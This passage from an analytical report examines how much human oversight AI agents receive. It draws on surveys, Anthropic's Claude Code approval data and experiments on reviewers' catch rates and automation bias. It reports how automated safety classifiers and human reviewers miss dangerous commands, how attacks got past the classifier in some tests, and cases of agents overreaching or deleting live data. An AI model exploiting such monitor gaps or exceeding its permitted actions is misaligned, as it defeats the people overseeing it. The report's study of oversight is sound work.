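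| Answer | All 140 respondents, August | Respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents, August | Same group, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already allow some low-risk changes without human review | 27% | 32% | 75% for this answer and the next combined |
| Building towards it within 12 months | 20% | 24% | |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 35% | 42% | 20% |
| Do not deploy autonomous agents | 16% | – | – |
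| Unsure | 2% | about 2% | – |

Among companies with autonomous agents, the share that allow unreviewed changes or are building towards them fell from 75% to 56%, while the share that expect to keep human approval roughly doubled. Of the three series, this is the only one that covers a specific action taking effect without a person's approval, so it comes closest to measuring full autonomy. But the companies that already allow such changes do so for particular low-risk agents or changes, and may review everything else.

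About 118 of the August respondents worked at companies that deploy autonomous agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. If July had a similar number, the margin for the fall would be about 12 points, and the true fall could be anywhere from 7 to 31 points. These margins cover only chance variation in a random sample. VentureBeat surveyed a separate group each month, made up of readers and panel members who chose to take part. People who had just had trouble with an agent, for example, may have been more willing to answer a survey about reliability.

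Plumb considers the larger share of buyers in the August group, where 53% of respondents had the final say over AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. This can't explain the fall, because buyers were more permissive than other respondents. In July 88% of buyers allowed unreviewed changes or were working on it, compared with roughly 65% of everyone else, assuming that both were equally likely to have agents. The larger share of buyers should have raised the August result to about 77%. Instead the overall result fell, and the figure for buyers fell to 61%.

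Other results in the same survey suggest that the groups differed in ways that job titles don't capture. Use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools appeared to rise from 31% to 59% in a month, which is very fast for companies choosing and installing software. But when VentureBeat asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, the share choosing human review barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August. If twice as many companies had really decided to keep human approval, some would presumably have planned to spend more on it, unless they already had enough reviewers.

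The speed of the change is another reason for caution. Companies rarely rebuild a release process in four weeks, but the 75% and the 56% both include plans, which a company can drop in one meeting. The August survey is therefore better evidence of what a group of technology buyers intended than of companies removing agents' permissions. Plumb notes that the survey came before the September essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development, and that the data don't show what made respondents more cautious.

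In the August results, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI before release said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous 12 months. A manager who has seen that happen has good reason to want more than a test score.

The 61% doesn't measure how often the tests fail, though, because a company with one failure in 500 releases counts the same as a company with one in five. Companies that release more features also have more chances to be counted. Nor does the figure include a comparison with human approval. A person may also have approved some of the features that passed the tests and then failed, in which case adding a reviewer would have changed nothing.

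### Product officers

In PYMNTS surveys, by contrast, the share of product officers who would not give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. The percentages suggest very small samples. If both surveys had the same number of respondents, the smallest number that fits is 60, with 59 refusing in August and 38 in November.

A 35-point fall between two random samples of 60 would be more than chance. But the respondents all had the same job, and each had to decide what counted as "meaningful" autonomy. Someone who had spent the autumn testing an agent that issues small refunds might have stopped considering that meaningful, and so answered differently even though the agent's autonomy hadn't changed.

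The PYMNTS and KPMG results needn't contradict each other either. KPMG's discomfort figure rose until the third quarter of 2025, when KPMG last reported it, while most of the PYMNTS decline came after August. Executives could have grown more wary until the end of the summer and less wary afterwards. KPMG's last discomfort figure, 61%, is also close to the share of product officers who still refused in November, which was almost two thirds.

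### More autonomy, more caution, or both

If autonomy were growing because companies were removing checks, we would expect a rising share to report that their agents act without review. Only the PYMNTS series points that way, and it measures willingness rather than practice. Growth in deployment is weaker evidence than it looks, because deployed agents include those that need human approval at every step. KPMG found that 73% of leaders were confident in their ability to manage AI risks at scale in the third quarter of 2026, up from 57% in the second. This confidence may make executives more willing to remove checks, but it may also come from checks they have just added.

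Growing caution would explain KPMG's 2025 results and the fall in VentureBeat's figures, but it explains less well why deployment rose over the same period. A company that trusted agents less each quarter could still deploy them under closer supervision, though we would expect deployment to slow at least somewhat. The only sharp drop in KPMG's series coincided with a change in what respondents called an agent.

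Cost may also explain some of the apparent caution. In KPMG's global survey, 49% of leaders said their organisation had delayed or scaled back agents because the expected costs had begun to outweigh the value. A company that narrows an agent's role to save on computing bills may still be happy with the agent's judgement.

The third possibility, that deployment and caution grow together, fits more of the evidence. Companies rarely write approval rules before they have agents. During a pilot, the people who built the agent usually watch what it does, so nobody needs a policy on who signs off. Once the agent handles real refunds or invoices, someone has to decide which actions it may take alone. As more companies deploy agents, more of them therefore adopt review rules.

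Bryan McGowan, who leads KPMG's US work on trusted AI, gave CIO Dive a similar account of the 2025 results. He said the simultaneous rise in safeguards and deployment was intentional and argued that companies have to scale agents and trust together. KPMG sells advice on how to do that, so it benefits from this interpretation, but the figures are consistent with it.

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026) put agent deployment at 67% among 100 technology leaders in the second quarter, compared with 53% in the general survey. The technology leaders were also more likely to report a lack of human oversight skills, such as knowing when to escalate a case (67% against 43%). This is some evidence that companies deploying more agents still review them, since companies that had stopped would have little reason to worry about finding skilled reviewers. But technology companies differ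 from others in many ways, and a company may report a shortage because it is deploying agents without enough people to check them.

The rules for human review are also incomplete. Only 35% of the leaders in KPMG's global survey said their organisation was very clear about where people should override, review or correct AI outputs, while about a quarter said this was unclear or had gaps. If companies deploy agents before settling these rules, some agents will run for months with no one sure whether a person should be checking their work.

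A researcher would have to follow the same companies over time to tell whether existing users are becoming more cautious or new adopters are driving the trend. If existing users were becoming more cautious, companies that had run agents for a year would be adding checkpoints. The average could also rise while those companies removed checkpoints, because new adopters tend to start with strict rules. VentureBeat's figures for companies with autonomous agents come closest to this test, but they mix long-standing users with companies that began that summer.

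### How review rules and unreviewed actions can rise together

The share of companies that require review can rise while the number of unreviewed actions also rises. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 use agents in the first year and 60 in the second. Half of the companies using agents require human review in the first year, and three quarters do in the second. Meanwhile, each company's agents go from 1,000 actions a month to 4,000 because they handle more kinds of work.

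| | First year | Second year, if "review" means every action | Second year, if "review" means one action in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using agents | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, companies that require review | 10 (50%) | 45 (75%) | 45 (75%) |
| Actions a month | 20,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Reviewed by a person | 10,000 | 180,000 | 18,000 |
| Not reviewed | 10,000 | 60,000 | 222,000 |
| Share not reviewed | 50% | 25% | 92.5% |

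In the middle column, the number of unreviewed actions has risen sixfold, even though companies have become more careful and people check a larger share of the actions. Among companies using AI, the share without a review rule halved, but the number of companies tripled and the actions per company quadrupled (0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6).

The last column differs only in what the rule requires. Companies with a rule checked every action in the first year, but they now use exception-based review and check only a tenth. As a result, the share of actions that go unreviewed rises from half to 92.5%. A survey of whether companies require human review would show 75% in either case, and a journalist could report growing caution in both.

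Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the share of executives in KPMG's survey who reported discomfort with autonomous agents rose from 28% to 61%, while deployment rose from 11% to 42%. If discomfort was equally common at companies with and without agents, the share of companies that had agents and did not report discomfort roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%, even as discomfort spread.

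Many of those companies will have reviewed their agents' work anyway, since not choosing one answer in a survey doesn't mean a company lets its agents run unchecked. The companies that reported discomfort may also have deployed agents more slowly, which would make the increase larger. The estimate also leaves out how many actions each company's agents take, which was the fastest-growing number in the example.

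## What do usage records show that surveys do not?

Usage records show what people do with an agent's approval settings. The best records come from software development, where many users have switched approvals off and the rest grant nearly every request. A survey of managers can miss this, because a company can require approval while its developers change the settings on their own machines. The records also show users stopping agents mid-task and rejecting their plans, so users who approve fewer actions may still be checking the agent's work.

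Almost all the published figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it measures and benefits if customers feel comfortable letting it run unsupervised. The figures cover individuals and hobby projects as well as companies.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from beginning to end. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or looking up a record) made by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could see each of these actions and its context but couldn't link the actions into sessions.

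During the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic interprets this as trust that builds gradually, though it says some users may have been adjusting the cautious default to suit themselves. Another possible explanation is that heavy users were more willing to auto-approve from the start. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so even the earliest of them needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 sessions.

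More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

These two trends are compatible because approving and interrupting are different ways of catching the same mistake. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a login error, and the agent tries to edit the wrong file. A new user who approves every action refuses the edit, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user with auto-approve on sees the edit appear on the screen and presses stop, but only after it has taken effect. This delay matters little for a file with a saved earlier version, but it would matter for a payment.

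Interruptions are suggestive evidence at best for Anthropic's conclusion that experienced users actively monitor the agent, because people interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input.

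Anthropic's post also plots auto-approval and interruptions separately against experience, so heavy users could include some who auto-approve everything and stop watching, and others who approve each step and interrupt often. Comparing the interruption rate in auto-approved sessions with the rate in other sessions would help show whether this is the case.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Like escalation at the refund desk, these stops don't catch mistakes the agent is confident about.

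### The longest runs

A small number of users were leaving Claude Code alone for much longer in early January 2026 than in late September 2025. The 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn barely changed, at about 45 seconds.

The figure fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers changed the mix of sessions. It also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Run length is only a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model does the same work in a shorter run without giving anyone more control, and a user may watch a 45-minute run from start to finish.

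The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. This is consistent with data from its own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, these users work for the company that makes the agent, and Claude judged which tasks succeeded.

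### Approvals, rejected plans and settings

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The company argues that many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate can't prove that reviewers approve requests without checking them. If 97 of every 100 requests are routine commands such as running a test, a careful reviewer would also approve those 97. The rate also leaves out actions that users have exempted from approval and sessions in which they turned approval requests off.

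Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. In the August figures, users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, so people evidently do use a checkpoint when it gives them something to decide.

But many of the rejections were probably requests for a better design, and rejecting a plan is rarely like refusing a dangerous command. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they negotiate plans with the agent over several rounds. One developer described asking the agent why it thought it needed two classes (units of code) and why it had arranged the folders as it did.

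According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode called bypass permissions, which reduces the number of requests users get by turning off almost all of the checks. This figure can't be treated as a continuation of the earlier rise from 20% to over 40%, because it combines all users and counts only the mode a session starts in.

62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a request to run a command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 1 percentage point a week.

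Many of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, also allows programs that delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% have broad rules of this kind. These could be shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or shares of the people with rules, in which case about a quarter of active users have a very broad rule.

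Some of this is less risky than it sounds. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypassing permissions only in isolated containers and virtual machines, which limit the damage an agent can do. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the 25% of sessions ran in one.

Some users skip the checks at work too. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Anthropic's automated reviewer because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely, according to Anthropic. Before that change, a Gusto manager could have accurately reported in a survey that the company's coding agent asks for approval by default, but the answer would have revealed little about what the engineers did.

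### An automated reviewer becomes the default

Anthropic responded by replacing most approval requests with an automated reviewer. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

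With auto mode, users who used to approve each action no longer see most actions, while users who used to bypass permissions now have an automated classifier reviewing actions. The classifier also ignores the broadest of the users' own rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run.

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

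| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| March | Auto mode became available as an option | Team plan first, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions start in auto mode | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| Late October | New sessions in most other Claude apps start in auto mode | Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By early December | Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode | Every plan, on recent versions of the software |

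Anthropic introduced the option in March as a research preview, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August it left Enterprise customers out of the new default so their administrators had time to review it, and said it planned to include them within about a month.

That change has now happened in Claude Code. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's documentation lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward, and only on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team in earlier versions. Anthropic's *Changelog* had reached version 2.1.251 by 29 August, so the wider default came later. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026), a developer's blog post from 23 November, also describes auto mode as the default on every plan.

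An enterprise that updates its software without changing its settings therefore no longer has a person approving most actions. Its administrators can choose a different starting mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. It is less clear whether the same is true of Anthropic's other apps, because in October Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default but gave no date.

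GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has taken a more cautious step with its coding agent. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that Copilot's assisted permissions became generally available on 26 October. A language model evaluates each request, approves the actions it classes as clearly safe, and leaves the rest for a person. This is exception-based review in which the AI chooses the exceptions. Companies can make assisted permissions the default and forbid the setting that allows everything.

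In software, approving an agent's individual actions is the first checkpoint. The second is usually a colleague's review of the finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that needs approval to join the shared code. In November 2026 Anthropic began offering to automate this review too. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* describes a test version in which the AI approves routine changes if the team's written policy allows it and sends riskier ones to a person. Anthropic warns that the tool may miss bugs and security flaws and advises most customers to begin in a mode that only observes.

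A team that uses both tools could let a routine change go from the first edit to the shared code without anyone approving the actions or the result. Setting the policy would then be the main human decision, much as writing the rule was when banks automated card payments.

### How developers describe their own checking

Logs show that a user clicked "approve" but not whether they read the request first. Developers in two independent studies answered questions about how they check an agent's work.

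Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 52.3% said they check the result after the agent finishes, and 30.8% said they review changes step by step.

The first figure includes developers who check the finished result and also supervise the agent in other ways. Respondents could choose several of the six options, and the percentages add up to 269%. The other options included interrupting or redirecting the agent when necessary (69.2%), setting limits in advance (50.5%), letting it run with little monitoring (40.2%) and watching which files it reads (26.2%). One developer could choose nearly all of these, because people check differently depending on the task. For example, 70.1% said they pay more attention when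 the work is important or risky.

Respondents' answers about attention varied with the wording of the question. When asked about permissions in general, 70.1% said they pay close attention, and 25.2% said their attention is limited or has declined. When asked how they handle requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think that figure is probably too low because it is self-reported. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading nothing.

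The respondents were volunteers, recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so they probably have stronger views on permissions than most developers.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers a year earlier, in July and August 2025. The three researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The researchers found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the work starts, planning with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing the result. Developers talked most about reviewing results and rarely monitored the agent live.

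This can be reconciled with the 69.2% in the later survey who interrupt or redirect the agent. The developers in 2025 gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to monitor. People can also interrupt often while watching only occasionally. If a user has a 9% chance of interrupting each turn, a 20-turn session has about an 85% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.91²⁰). The user could reasonably answer that they interrupt the agent when necessary, even though they let 91% of its turns run.

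The interviewed developers also differ in how they review the result. One reads and approves every line of code that will go into a larger system. Others use quicker checks. Some treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did, and some accept passing tests as proof that the code is correct, even when the agent wrote the tests. Others skim the agent's summary, or trust it because they don't know the programming language well enough to judge. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of code agents produce.

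KPMG found that about half of large companies have a person validate an agent's outputs without overseeing each action. In software, that validation could mean reading every line of code or glancing at a list of passed tests.

### Refunds, claims and hiring

The best published record of agents outside coding is Anthropic's sample of tool calls by its customers' agents. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, a much looser standard than human approval of each action. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

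These shares could be too high or too low. Claude did the classifying, and the researchers' checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates as upper bounds. But Anthropic can't see what happens later in a customer's systems, where an employee might review work that looked fully automatic.

Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but the share of tasks that include an irreversible call can be much larger. Suppose 100 coding tasks take 200 reversible calls each, and 10 refunds take six calls each, two of which (the payment and the reply to the customer) are irreversible. Only 20 of the 20,060 calls are irreversible, or 0.1%, yet 10 of the 110 tasks (9%) include an irreversible call. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, as coding agents do.

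The 0.8% figure also depends on how "irreversible" is defined. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, whereas Safin and Balta classed their document-sorting system's emails as reversible. Because the total is so small, reclassifying one common action could change it considerably.

Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most, and Anthropic published no separate rate of human involvement for any of them. It also scored groups of similar actions for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Automatic cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 and retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test.

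The shift towards auto-approval probably won't happen in the same way in a claims or hiring department. Developers often choose their own permission settings, while a claims handler usually can't turn off an approval step the company has built in. A manager would more likely make the change, perhaps by raising the limit for automatic refunds from $200 to $500. Approving by reflex could spread to these departments much more easily, because someone who gets hundreds of similar proposals a day has the same reasons to stop reading them as a developer does.

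Interrupting an agent is much less useful when the harmful step takes a second and is hard to undo, as with a refund. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the company may hire someone else before anyone notices the mistake.

An agent's work is also harder to check outside software development. Developers can run code to see whether it works, but no equivalent test shows whether an insurer was right to refuse a claim. A reviewer would have to read the file and judge the case again, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Anthropic expects that the effort of checking could slow the growth of trust in law, medicine and finance.

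Insurers, banks and employers may already have records that would settle some of these questions, but few have an obvious reason to publish them. Such records would show how long a reviewer keeps a case open, how often the reviewer changes the AI's proposal, and when the company last raised a limit.

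## Does human review catch the errors it is meant to catch?

Human reviewers often miss the errors they are meant to catch. In four experiments with AI agents in 2026, reviewers stopped between 14% and 76% of the wrong or unsafe actions. The rate was lowest when people were approving a run of routine requests with one dangerous command among them. It was highest when every second request was unsafe and the screen linked each request to the evidence.

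### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic reported the largest of these experiments when it made its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, where they approved or refused an agent's requests in an artificial test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

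The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other cells in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
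| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company used both a human and an automated reviewer and let either one stop a command, it would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer would stop alone.

The testers were also less useful when the automated reviewer failed. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably looked harmless to both, so two reviewers in a row can give less protection than their separate catch rates suggest.

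The result also depends on who has the final say. Under exception-based review, the automated reviewer would only flag commands, and a person would decide on each flagged one. If that person decided as the testers did, the company would stop just 137 commands, or 13%.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign that people look harder at a request when a model has singled it out. Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance for $12. One group decided on all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the seven. For another group, a model approved eight actions and escalated the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked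 53.9% of the seven.

Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted. In the group that reviewed everything, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The researcher chose the labels "required" and "overreach", and a real user might want the phone call.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic's testers were not risking their own code, customers or jobs. People have little reason to refuse a deletion in an environment they think is disposable, so they may do better when protecting their own work. On the other hand, people tend to be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that won the comparison.

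A catch rate doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or the automated reviewer refused in the experiment. According to company figures cited in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test from earlier in 2026, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones in ordinary use. The test itself used 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a higher miss rate, largely because the automated reviewer didn't check file edits.

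The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If testers who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to reach 50, part of the fall reflects that difference between the groups rather than fatigue.

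Anthropic also examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

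These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs under each arrangement. Suppose there are 100,000 manual and 100,000 automated sessions, and 63 of each type are harmful, so the two are equally safe. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because longer runs contain more that looks unusual, and again catch all 63 harmful ones, the share is only 2.4%.

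Users also choose their own settings. Someone working on a live database may keep manual approval because the work is risky, and a mistake there can do more damage whoever reviews it. If people save the automated reviewer for their most ambitious tasks, the comparison could instead understate its advantage. Anthropic gives no session counts, so the comparison adds only modest support to the experiment.

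Outside firms have tested the automated reviewer against deliberate attacks but did not compare it with human reviewers. According to Anthropic, it missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed for it, and 7% after improvements. In tests by another firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of Anthropic's models with the automated reviewer on. This was mostly due to the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average with the checks off. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later independent report in which attacks succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs.

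Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves is more consistent with the experiment than it may seem. The testers had no warning that one request mattered more than the rest, whereas an engineer about to change a live payment system knows in advance to read closely.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Fatigue can explain only part of the low catch rate, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Automation bias, the rarity of errors, lack of time and poor information can all affect a reviewer who is not tired.

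*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw each image alongside a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

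Studies with newer AI systems have similar findings. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when using a state-of-the-art language model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which correct AI advice greatly improved the decisions of 223 healthcare professionals, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

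Doctors may be less suggestible in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, compared notes that physicians wrote with and without an AI system's help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the AI's text. But doctors who write their own notes may still overlook errors in the AI's summary, which the comparison did not test.

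In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks and a coding agent to study how they checked its code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with available results (39%), even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Of the 43 defects they missed, they had given 34 a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager will therefore learn little about whether reviewers are right by asking how confident they are.

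The order of the tasks seemed to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a single good result may be enough to lower someone's guard. If one refund in fifty is wrong, a support worker sees 49 correct refunds for every wrong one, and would be right 98% of the time by approving them all.

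Rarity may also help explain why Yan's participants stopped about 60% of unrequested actions and Anthropic's testers stopped only 14% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants should have refused more than a third of the actions in their simulated day, while Anthropic's testers had only one request to refuse in a whole session. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions ("buy a $25 airport lounge pass") instead of commands, and had just answered questions about which actions they would allow.

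Time also matters, although its effect is hard to isolate. Participants in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into fixing it. They also spent a larger share of their time on the successful tasks not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that measures reviewers by cases closed per hour discourages them from taking that time.

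### What the screen leaves out

Even a careful reviewer can't catch a mistake that the screen doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A few steps later, the agent copies raw invoice data into a file called report.csv and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the filename looks ordinary, so the request is wrong only because of where the file's contents came from.

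Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests of this kind, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
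| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence appeared to help further, but after adjustment the effect could have ranged from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration. With the two fuller screens, the volunteers took at least twice as long as with the short description and rejected slightly more of the legitimate requests. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

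Real incidents show the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to act without asking.

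A more detailed account from the agent doesn't necessarily help, since it can repeat the agent's mistake. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One participant, who had asked for a pizza, believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, when the basket held only two. The researchers later built a clearer screen and tested it with 12 participants, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate overall. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

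Automation can also reduce the knowledge that reviewers need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise her argument, automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the system fails. A support worker who has handled thousands of complaints may recognise a photo of damage that doesn't fit the story, but someone hired after the agent took over has only seen its proposals.

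In the coding study, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small, but the gap between advanced programmers and beginners fits Bainbridge's argument. If agents take over the tasks on which beginners used to learn, companies may find it harder to replace their best reviewers.

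### When a person makes a better system worse

A reviewer who can overrule an AI system can also replace its correct decisions with wrong ones. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding comparison, because a doctor with an AI system can outperform a doctor without one and still do worse than the system by itself.

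*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial of 50 physicians, published in 2024. Physicians who could consult a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, while those using only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference within the range of chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model therefore gained almost none of its advantage, presumably because they often set its answers aside. The radiologists had made the opposite mistake and followed bad suggestions, so both groups had trouble telling good advice from bad.

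Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right. A reviewer corrects five of its ten mistakes but also changes two correct decisions to wrong ones, leaving 93 correct. If the reviewer wrongly changes eight correct decisions instead of two, only 87 are correct, which is worse than with no review. As the system becomes more accurate, there are fewer mistakes for the reviewer to correct and more correct decisions that the reviewer could wrongly change.

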